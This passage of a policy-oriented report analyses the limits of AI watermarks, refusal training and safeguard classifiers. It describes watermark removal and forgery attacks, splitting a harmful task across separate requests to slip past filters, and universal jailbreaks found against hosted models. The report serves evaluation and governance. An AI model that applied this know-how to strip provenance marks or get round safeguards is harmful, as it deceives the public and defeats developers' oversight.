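5. The winners meet in the next round, which uses a fresh set of bits, until one word remains.

Three rounds need eight candidates. The published experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion candidates, so it can be easier to calculate the result directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula. Suppose a word has probability *p* before a round and its bit is *b*, which is either 0 or 1. If all the words with bit 1 have total probability *r*, the word's probability after the round is *p*(1 + *b* − *r*).

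Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4. If only "overcast" has a bit of 1, its probability rises to 0.84. If only "grey" does, the probability of "overcast" falls to 0.36. If their bits are equal, it stays at 0.6. The four combinations of bits are equally likely, so the average is exactly 0.6. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a theorem that the average equals the original probability for any number of words and rounds, as long as each match has two competitors. With three competitors per match, the average for "overcast" would be 0.588. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for operators who want a stronger watermark and will accept some loss of quality.

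The guarantee holds on average over seeds. With one fixed key, the watermark always favors the same next words after the same four words, so repeated answers to one prompt become more alike. To avoid loops within an answer, the software turns the watermark off when a four-word context recurs.

### Counting favoured words

A detector for the favoured-word scheme counts. Let *T* be the number of words in a text, *s* the number of favoured words, and *g* the share that would be favoured by chance. The detector computes

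*z* = (*s* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)),

which is how many standard deviations the count lies above chance. In a 200-word passage with *g* = 0.5, chance predicts 100 favoured words. If the passage has 130, *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, so their detector would flag it. If someone rewrites the passage and the count drops to 115, *z* is only 2.1 and the detector misses it.

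A threshold of 4 gives about 32 false alarms per million human texts. Lowering it to 2 would catch the rewritten passage but would also flag about 23,000 human texts per million. Even 32 false alarms can matter if marked text is rare. If a detector checked a million human texts and 100 marked ones, and correctly flagged 98 of the marked texts, about a quarter of all its flags would be wrong.

False alarms can be more common than the formula predicts, as *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports for passages of exactly this length and share of favoured words. Repetition may be one cause. If "Obama" is a favoured word after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name will score too high, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. The normal approximation behind *z* is another source of error.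 The method in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids it by deciding independently whether to favour each word, which permits an exact test.

Detection depends as much on the length of the text as on the threshold. In the rewritten passage, 57.5 per cent of the words are still favoured. If that share stayed the same in a longer text, *z* would grow with the square root of the length and pass 4 at just over 700 words. The same rewriting tool could therefore defeat the detector on a short post but not on an essay.

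Kirchenbauer and colleagues work through a harder case for the attacker, a 1,000-word text made entirely of favoured words. Each changed word also alters the split for the next word, so an attacker who knows the splits can spoil 400 words by changing 200. That leaves 600 favoured words and a *z* of 6.3. An attacker who doesn't know the splits would spoil only about one word per change, and by the same arithmetic would have to change roughly 440 words to bring *z* below 4.

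Detectors for SynthID-Text use similar arithmetic. The bits of the chosen words behave like fair coin flips in unmarked text, but 1s make up more than half of them in marked text. *TextSeal* (2026) scores the bits with the same kind of *z*-score, giving more weight to early rounds because they carry more evidence.

No detector can find a watermark where the model had no choice of words. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, which only "Mathematica" can correctly complete. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) measured the effect by running the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked passages, the detector caught 39 per cent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. It did barely better than chance on computer code.

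If the evidence grew with the square root of length, doubling the length would have raised detection from 39 to about 72 per cent. Detection probably fell short because some passages allow few plausible next words, however long they are. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to predict the next word with more certainty, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

### What "Watermarks in the Sand" rules out

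Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark could withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the quality of the output. They proved that no strong watermark exists under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output answers the original prompt as well as the marked one did.
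- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can turn one good answer into any other.

The attack is simple. The attacker replaces a few words, keeps the change if the quality hasn't dropped, undoes it otherwise, and repeats. After enough changes, the text is close to a random draw from all the good answers and no longer depends on the key. The detector can flag only a small share of those answers, because otherwise it would also flag many human ones. If its false-alarm rate is *f*, the final text escapes with a probability close to 1 − *f*. (The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half of that, because it makes the second assumption only for outputs of at least roughly median quality.)

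The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the developer chose. The result applies to images and sound as well as text, and a better-designed watermark can't avoid it while both assumptions hold. The assumptions may fail for a prompt with only one good answer, but a developer can't watermark that answer either.

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which survive copying and light editing. Zhang and colleagues think these can help keep AI-generated text out of training data or make cheating less convenient.

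The theorem also gives little information about how much work the attack takes. The number of attempted changes is at most proportional to *t*/*q*, where *q* is the chance that a change preserves quality and *t* is the number of successful changes needed to remove all trace of the starting text. The theorem doesn't give a value for *t*, which might be a few hundred for one kind of text and extremely large for another. Zhang and colleagues removed watermarks from the output of several real schemes, but they describe their general attack as "not very efficient".

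The attack also preserves an answer's quality but not necessarily its meaning. That is enough for a cheating student, who needs only another essay that would get the same grade. Someone disguising the origin of a particular statement must also preserve its meaning, which rules out many of the changes the attack could make.

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that watermarks are easy to remove. Even a fairly weak model that adds no watermark can paraphrase a text, and a user with a free public detector can keep adjusting the text until the test comes back negative. The theorem doesn't imply that removal is easy, and only experiments can show how much effort it takes. The point about detectors matters for law because the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content commits signatories to provide detection systems. These help honest readers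 check a text but could also help an attacker check whether the mark is gone.

Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models get better at judging and altering text. They imagine asking a model for an answer that also meets an arbitrary mathematical condition, one that only a single good answer satisfies. The models of 2023 could not do this, but a model that could would have no freedom left to hide a watermark in its answer.

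### Limits on refusals and filters

The best-known proof about refusals concerns behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training makes the weight of the badly behaved part small, but a prompt can raise it again, because text typical of that part shifts the model's predictions towards more of the same. The paper proves that if this weight is above zero before any prompt, and the two parts are different enough, some prompt will make the model act almost entirely like its badly behaved part.

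A simplified calculation shows why reducing *a* helps less than one might expect. Suppose the odds in favour of the badly behaved part start at about *a*, and each sentence of a prompt multiplies them by *e*, about 2.7. The odds become even after roughly ln(1/*a*) sentences, which is about 14 if *a* is one in a million. Cutting *a* to one in a billion makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, but raises the number of sentences needed to only about 21.

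Wolf and colleagues extend the result, under some further assumptions, to models that start with a protective instruction and to conversations with a length limit on each turn. They also extend it to systems that generate several answers and return the best-behaved one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that picking the best of several answers achieves nearly the best possible trade-off between a high reward score and little drift from the original model. This finding is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' result because it concerns average performance, while theirs concerns the worst prompt an adversary can find.

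The theorem no longer applies if developers can reduce *a* to zero, perhaps by keeping the dangerous material out of the training data. They can also get around it by adding protection outside the model, such as a classifier that detects suspicious prompts or a reviewer who closes the user's account. Although the theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, it doesn't determine how much work an attacker needs to find it against a real product.

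*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) distinguishes screening requests and answers by form, such as with a list of banned phrases, from screening them by meaning. It shows that screening by meaning can be undecidable, so no program can give the correct verdict in every case. A filter can still stop everything dangerous by blocking whatever it can't classify, but it will then refuse some legitimate requests. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, though the result doesn't show how common they will be.

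Glukhov and co-authors' other argument is easier to apply to real products. If each step of a harmful task is acceptable alone, a user can request the steps separately and combine the answers. A filter that judges one answer at a time has nothing to block, however accurate it is. The user must know how to divide the task and reassemble the results, so this probably helps an expert more than a novice. A host that reviews an account's whole history might notice the combination, unless the user spreads the requests over several accounts or companies. Glukhov and co-authors conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and not expect better AI filters to solve it.

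### When a firm obeys a marking law

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that potential offenders weigh what they gain from an offence against the expected punishment. In the simplest version, a firm complies with a law when

*C* < *pF*,

where *C* is the cost of compliance, *p* the chance of a penalty and *F* its size.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a provider that ignored the law for a year would owe $1.825 million. If compliance cost $1 million a year, the provider would comply only if it thought its chance of paying the penalty was above 55 per cent.

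The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its marking rules. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. If compliance costs €1 million, a 1.7 per cent chance of the maximum fine is enough to make complying less expensive on average than risking the fine. Regulators may impose much less, though, and if the fine is €3 million, the chance has to be about 33 per cent.

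For small and medium-sized firms, the EU cap is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000, and even a certain fine of that size would not persuade it to spend €1 million on compliance.

The computing cost of a text watermark is much lower than in these examples. In one test by Dathathri and colleagues, SynthID-Text increased generation time by 0.57 per cent. Lost customers may cost more. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users who cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark. A law that also covers competitors can reduce this part of *C*, because customers who dislike watermarks then have fewer alternatives.

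The chance of a penalty depends partly on technology, because a regulator has to detect that a mark is missing. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. A published test found nothing in ten initial set-ups, even though Anthropic stated that the model was watermarked. A redesigned test found an unusual pattern, but the model had refused some requests much more often than others, so the planned decision was inconclusive. An unmarked model from another developer also produced a pattern of similar size.

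A regulator using such tests could not reliably tell a compliant firm from one that had switched its watermark off. Giving auditors access to the key and the system's settings would raise *p* without changing the fine. Nemecek and colleagues call for independent audits of how companies manage their keys, and for companies to disclose whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text such as code.

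Deterrence is weakest against people whom the authorities can't identify or reach. For an anonymous user who runs an open-weight generator at home, the chance of being penalized, *p*, is close to zero, so even a very large penalty, *F*, has little effect. That user can also run the generator without a watermark, so the technical fix and the institutional fix are both weak against the same person.

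### How much time access limits buy

Compute access controls, unlike fines, are meant to make a capability unaffordable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) argues that better chips and algorithms let more people reach any given capability, but also let the largest developers reach new capabilities first. Access limits therefore delay the spread of a capability, and a simple formula gives an estimate of how long the delay lasts.

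If the computing power needed for a capability falls *k*-fold each year, and an adversary's supply stays fixed, denial lasts

ln(needed / available) / ln(*k*) years.

If the adversary has a tenth of what it needs and *k* is 3, this comes to 2.1 years. A hundredfold gap lasts 4.2 years. Each further tenfold tightening adds another 2.1 years but is probably harder to enforce than the last. If the adversary's own supply doubles every year, the tenfold gap lasts only 1.3 years.

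A *k* of 3 fits most of the available estimates. In 2024, researchers led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Their central estimate implies a *k* of 2.8 and a delay of 2.2 years for a tenfold gap. The ends of the interval imply delays of 1.4 and 3.9 years. Mosaic claimed a tenfold cut in the price of GPT-3's performance over two years, which implies a *k* of 3.2.

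The right value of *k* depends on the adversary. Ho's estimate covers only better algorithms, so *k* is higher for someone limited by money, who also benefits from cheaper chips. It may be lower for someone limited to small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and co-authors, 2025) found that much of the improvement since 2012 depended on training at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates suggested.

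The formula assumes the adversary must train its own model. If someone steals the weights of a capable model, or another developer publishes a comparable one, the remaining delay falls to almost nothing. This could happen quickly, since Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Denying chips to a terrorist group does little if a well-funded developer publishes a model the group can download. To delay misuse by two years, a government would have to restrict the developers who might release such a model, which is a much larger task than restricting the people who might misuse it.

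### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and an identity check misses 20 per cent. If the misses are independent, 2 per cent of attacks (0.1 × 0.2) get past both.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of attackers use a stolen copy of the model, which bypasses the filter and the identity check together. To keep the overall failure rates at 10 and 20 per cent, the two layers must miss 5.3 and 15.8 per cent of the remaining attacks. If those misses are independent, the combined failure rate is

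0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 ≈ 0.058.

Nearly three times as many attacks succeed as under full independence, and the common cause accounts for most of the successful ones. Even a perfect filter on the company's servers would not stop the 5 per cent of attackers who never use those servers.

Layers of protection work better together when they depend on different things. An attacker who steals a model bypasses its developer's filter and identity check, but a company that sells DNA can still screen the attacker's orders. The layers may not be fully independent, because the stolen model might help the attacker deceive the DNA supplier. If the developer's safeguards fail 10 per cent of the time, and that help raised the supplier's failure rate from 20 to 50 per cent, the combined failure rate would rise from 2 to 5 per cent.

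Attackers can also learn from their failures. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing both layers, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average. But suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can reuse any method that has already beaten the first. Getting past the first layer takes 10 attempts on average. The last of these also has a 20 per cent chance of passing the second layer, so the attacker needs an average of 4 more, for a total of 14. A company can make this harder by returning the same message whichever layer blocked the request, but this also makes it harder for honest users to learn why it refused their requests.

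## Laboratory tests of watermarks and provenance metadata

Experiments on images give some idea of how much work it takes to remove a watermark, which the impossibility theorem for strong watermarks doesn't establish. The best image watermark survives almost everything ordinary users do to a picture, but very few of the attacks specialists have designed to remove it.

### Ordinary edits to images

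SynthID-Image is Google's invisible watermark for pictures. One neural network adds the watermark to a finished image by slightly changing its pixels, and another looks for it. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Gowal, Bunel and colleagues compared SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, with seven rival models. They marked 10,000 photographs and put them through 30 everyday changes, including rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. They set each detector to wrongly flag about one in a thousand unmarked images.

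| Treatment | SynthID-O detected | Best rival (WAM) detected |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 edits, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 edits, harshest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Changes of geometry, harshest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined, harshest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

At the harshest settings, SynthID-O missed 28 in 10,000 marked images and WAM missed 1,663. Human raters found fewer new blemishes in images marked with SynthID-O than in those marked with any rival scheme. StegaStamp, an older scheme, withstood noise and compression perfectly but left the most visible traces.

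Google chose the edits and trains SynthID on a wide range of similar ones, so the comparison probably favours its own system. The test also used photographs, whereas people often ask image generators for logos, sketches and pixel art, which are harder to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues note that an operator can choose not to mark nearly uniform images. Detecting the watermark is also easier than reading the message inside it, which can identify the model or customer that produced the picture. After the harshest combined edits, the detector read only 89 per cent of the message's bits correctly.

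### Purpose-built removal

Everyday edits test resistance to accidental damage. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security against deliberate attacks impossible. Their main goal is to make attacks too expensive to run at scale for anyone without inside access to the system.

Results from August 2026 suggest that Google hasn't achieved this. In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried nine removal methods, two of them their own, on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. Eight methods removed the watermark from every picture. The ninth, which belongs to a type that Google had specifically trained SynthID-Image to withstand, didn't remove it from any.

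Twenty pictures is a small sample, but a method that succeeds 20 times out of 20 probably has a true success rate above 86 per cent. A bigger concern is that the team couldn't run the detector directly. Google hasn't released the detection code, so they asked the Gemini chatbot, which offers a public check, whether each picture carried the mark. Gemini gave a verdict but no score, so they couldn't see how close each picture came to the threshold. The failed method provides a useful control, because Gemini still found the watermark in all 20 pictures after that treatment. The pictures carried the watermark that Google uses in its own products, so the result doesn't directly contradict the figures for SynthID-O.

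Removing the watermarks reduced image quality somewhat. On the team's combined quality score, the eight successful methods ranged from 1.21 to 3.87, while the failed one scored 4.07. A gentler setting of the best method still removed every watermark, but it typically changed pixel values by 5 per cent of their full range. That matters little to someone who only wants a convincing picture. The faster of the team's own methods takes half a second per image on one professional graphics processor, or about 170,000 images a day, while an older method takes more than 700 seconds per image.

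Cao and colleagues also attacked nine academic watermarks, eight of which carry a message. In those eight, an average of 94 per cent of the message bits were still correct after ordinary JPEG compression, compared with 53 per cent after the team's best attack, where guessing would get 50. Some schemes did better than the 53 per cent average, including VINE, where 65 per cent of the bits were still correct. If a message had 100 bits, 65 correct ones would be three standard deviations above chance, and a detector that knew the message could still flag the image.

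### Forgery

Forging a watermark makes a detector attribute content to a generator that didn't make it. Someone could add a watermark to a genuine photograph of a crime, and the person it incriminates could then dismiss it as AI-generated. Removing a watermark causes the opposite error, letting AI-generated content pass as unmarked. Viewers are then no worse off than if nobody had marked it, unless they have learned to treat unmarked pictures as real. A watermark may be hard to remove but easy to forge, so detection rates after editing don't measure the risk of forgery.

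*Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) repeated an earlier forgery experiment on Tree-Ring, an academic watermark known for surviving compression, cropping and blurring. The genuine detector accepted all six properly marked images, none of the six unmarked ones, and five of the six forgeries. Each forgery took about five and a half minutes on a free online computing service and did not require the secret key.

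This was a student project with a single watermark key, and five successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent. It mainly confirms that the earlier result holds on much cheaper equipment. The forgeries were newly generated pictures, so the experiment shows that someone can falsely attribute an image to a generator, but not that the same method works on a real photograph.

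Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, tested forgeries made by altering existing unmarked images, with similar results. They scored detection on a scale where 1 is perfect separation from unmarked images and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Forged images scored close to 1 for the existing schemes they tested, even though the forger had seen only one marked image. After a removal attack, marked images from four schemes scored below 0.1.

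A score that far below 0.5 means that the attacked images looked less marked than images that were never marked, which is a sign of tampering. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a detector that looks for deviations in both directions. They also varied the watermark with the content of the picture, so that a pattern copied from one image doesn't fit another. Their design did better than existing schemes against three removal and three forgery attacks. However, they assumed that attackers didn't know how it worked, so an attacker who has read the paper may do better.

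### Combining metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Provenance metadata is much harder to forge than a watermark because it carries a cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if anyone changes the metadata or the content. But it is very easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't copy the metadata, and some social media sites delete it when a user uploads an image. Nothing in the resulting image shows that the original had metadata.

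The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, February 2026) examined whether other marks can make up for this. It considered a file that a company creates and signs online with C2PA metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and stores in a database, and similar pictures get similar codes. The study then listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get after various attacks and errors.

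Twenty of the 60 scenarios gave high confidence in the file's origin. In 16 of these, the file still had its signed record and matched it. In the other four, the attached record was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored copy that matched the file. The list counts common and rare outcomes equally, so 20 in 60 isn't a success rate. The figure comes from working through scenarios on paper, not from attacking real files.

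All 20 combinations require the file to match the signed original exactly, which limits how useful a durable watermark is. If a platform only strips the metadata, the watermark can recover the record. If the platform also compresses the picture, the watermark may well survive, as it did in Google's test, but the file no longer matches and confidence drops to low. The watermark then shows where the picture probably came from, but not whether someone has since changed what it depicts.

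Fingerprints never gave high confidence on their own. Two different pictures can produce the same fingerprint, so a person has to check each match, and Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study, warns of significant costs at scale. The summary also excludes records signed on a conventional offline camera or computer from high confidence, because the device's owner can often tamper with its software and make it sign a false statement. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but the record may have been false from the start.

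Even accurate marks can mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to retouch a tiny part of a real photograph, the tool correctly marks the result as AI-edited, but a website that displays only "AI" makes the whole photograph look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edits are. They also suggest that public tools display only high-confidence results, though such tools will have nothing to report about many pictures. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in a conclusion that puts C2PA records first.

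### Text watermarks, and who can test them

Nemecek and colleagues tested how reliably SynthID-Text's watermark can be detected in text and whether it makes the writing worse. The detection rate was at most 59 per cent for 400 tokens of prose. They gave 500 open-ended prompts to each of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they generated one watermarked answer, one unwatermarked answer from the same random starting point, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different one. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ. The researchers did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

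| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: change between two unmarked runs | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: marked answer's win rate with an AI judge | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code: marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code: unmarked programs that passed their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Detection score, prose (0.5 is chance) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
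| Detection score, code (0.5 is chance) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark changed prose no more than a new random starting point did, as measured by the judge's preferences and by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for another language model to predict. Gemma's programs were as good with the watermark as without it, but Llama's pass rate was 3.1 percentage points lower with it. The margin of error for that drop extends just beyond five points, the largest difference the team had decided in advance to treat as negligible. SynthID-Text leaves word probabilities unchanged only on average across keys, so the key used may have happened to lower Llama's pass rate, which could be checked by testing many keys.

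The watermark is faint in code, and most of these programs were also short. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. When Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude, many users complained that it would spoil their code. These results suggest that watermarking code is a larger problem for the company, which has to make its output detectable, than for users.

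The experiment used English prompts, an AI judge instead of human readers, and a simple detector. It tested the published method rather than a commercial product because no company lets outsiders turn off its watermark for comparison. Nemecek and colleagues sort public claims about text watermarks by who could check them.

| Who could check | Example of a claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
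| Anyone | The watermark adds no hidden characters | Inspecting the product's output |
| Outsiders with the vendor's help | The watermark doesn't make this product's answers worse | Matched answers with the watermark on and off |
| Nobody until new institutions exist | The watermark can't identify the user | An independent audit of the secret keys |

Some claims belong in two rows, such as how well SynthID-Text survives paraphrasing. Outsiders can test this on open-weight models, but to test a version that a company has deployed, they need that company's detector. Google compared user feedback on watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no difference, but it ran the comparison itself and published only overall results.

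The last row is the hardest to test because a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text to its user by checking which key matches. Each text would look the same as it would under a single shared key, so no experiment on the output can rule this out. Neither users who suspect surveillance nor a company that denies it can prove their claim.

Nemecek and colleagues want vendors to allow key audits, disclose settings, and release matched answers and a detector that reports scores. They also call for a common test protocol and a shared way to query every company's detector, which no vendor can supply alone. The watermark is a technical fix, but outsiders can't establish how well a deployed one works without an institutional fix.

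More openness could also weaken the watermark. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before anyone makes a watermark detector public. For software that detects AI content without relying on a watermark, they recommend giving trusted partners only a verdict, without a score, because scores help attackers learn how to fool the software. Nemecek and colleagues suggest a compromise that gives scores only to accredited parties. That seems better, though someone would have to accredit them.

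### Languages and cultures

A single detection rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven widely used sets of watermark tests: three for text, two for images, and one each for video and audio. Only the audio set, AudioMarkBench, included results by language or population group. It covered 25 languages and found that, after certain distortions, detectors falsely reported a watermark in women's speech more often than in men's.

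The review cites individual studies with similar evidence for text. When students used AI only for permitted corrections, essays by non-native English speakers picked up a stronger watermark than those by native speakers, probably because the AI changed more of their words. Non-native speakers were therefore more likely to look like cheats under the same rules. Translation, by contrast, reduces detection of common text watermarks almost to chance. For images, the review found no published study of whether detection varies with cultural content or the people depicted.

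Some of the same researchers have begun to fill this gap for text. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) tests six watermarks on three open-weight models in eleven languages, and finds that most of the inequality in detection is between language families. Some apparent detection failures came from badly set thresholds, which an operator can correct for each language. Surprisingly, the schemes that distorted the text most were those that in theory leave the model's word probabilities unchanged. The reassuring results for English prose may therefore not hold for other languages.

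### Why coverage needs other evidence

Laboratory tests measure how resistant marks are, using content that already carries one, so they can't show how much AI-made content is marked. Google had put SynthID-Image on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, but nobody knows what share of all AI-made images that represents. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no mark, though software that looks for general signs of AI generation can catch some of it. They speculate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95 per cent accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but they cite tests in which off-the-shelf detectors did much worse.

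Suppose that generators with a watermark produce 60 per cent of AI-made pictures and nobody tries to remove the watermark. By Google's figures for everyday edits, replacing WAM with SynthID-O would raise the share of all AI-made pictures that a checker can identify from 54 to 60 per cent. Keeping WAM, the weaker watermark, but extending it to 80 per cent of pictures would raise the share to about 72 per cent. For ordinary users, a rule that gets more companies to mark their output could therefore help more than a better watermark. It would do much less against a deliberate deceiver, who can use the generators that produce the unmarked 20 per cent.

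## Laboratory tests of refusal training and other model safeguards

If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another, just as someone trying to deceive people can switch to an image generator that adds no watermark. Tests of safeguards against misuse therefore need to show how much work it takes to break a well-defended model and how much less protected other models are. Most published tests concern hosted models, which run on computers the company controls.

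### How a company protects a hosted model

Protection starts before training, when the developer filters the data the model will learn from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety measures for the model family launched in July 2026, mentions filters for personal information and harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. A developer can filter out texts on dangerous viruses or hacking in the same way.

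The developer then trains the model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. These two aims are in tension. OpenAI tested this layer separately, using difficult biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, avoided giving an unsafe answer to 94.3 per cent of the most severe prompts, slightly below the 95.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But it answered 98.9 per cent of the harmless prompts, up from 91.7 per cent. That is a good trade-off for most users, provided that something else catches the extra unsafe answers.

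Safeguard classifiers are supposed to help block harmful content. In GPT-5.6 Sol, one kind monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Classifiers make mistakes, so companies have to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary of what they block usually reaches only other harmless material.

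Finally, the company monitors accounts with automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and it can ban users. It can also reserve the most sensitive capabilities for vetted customers.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. It also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, which gives the safeguards many chances to stop it. If each exchange had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting past them, an attacker would complete 50 in a row about 0.5 per cent of the time. A universal jailbreak largely removes this protection because the same technique keeps working, so testers concentrate on jailbreaks of this kind.

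Much of this protection disappears when a developer publishes the model's weights. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes open-weight models as particularly hard to safeguard.

| Layer | On a hosted model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | Stays in place, but retraining may restore the knowledge |
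| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Stays in place until someone trains it away, which is cheap |
| Safeguard classifiers | Software blocks dangerous requests and answers | Work only if the person running the model leaves them on |
| Account monitoring | The company finds and bans suspicious users | Stops, because the developer can't see how people use their own copies |

### Expert attacks on the best-defended models

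By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

Breaking the safeguards had become much harder, though. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to develop a new technique. A novice would probably need far longer.

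This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute often found it much easier to jailbreak a model for other kinds of harmful request, partly because some classifiers cover only one subject. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because blocking harmless requests by mistake does less damage. The fortyfold rise shows what a company can achieve in a favourable case and doesn't measure how much safeguards improved in general.

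Results from 2026 suggest that even the best safeguards fail against skilled attackers. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may become a less useful measure of its resistance, because an attacker can use computing power instead. The Institute's experts also broke GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a single jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, it disclosed that the Institute had also found universal jailbreaks for that model's cyber safeguards, often within hours.

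Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, and none seems to have been confirmed since. 0DIN, a security company that catalogues jailbreaks, found that 130 techniques in its collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before it finished testing.

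The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 over a safeguard failure shows how a hosted model can be repaired. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts that the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model on 12 June, and that Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

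Anthropic considers the original bypass minor because it unlocked routine defensive work and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company distinguishes such cases from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal jailbreaks. The repair took less than three weeks and reached every user at once. Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry, since nobody could use its newest model in the meantime.

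### The same attacks on four companies' models

The Institute doesn't name the companies in its comparisons, so customers and regulators can't use them to find out whose safeguards are weak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) names the companies it compares. The team, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested the leading models of four companies in July 2026.

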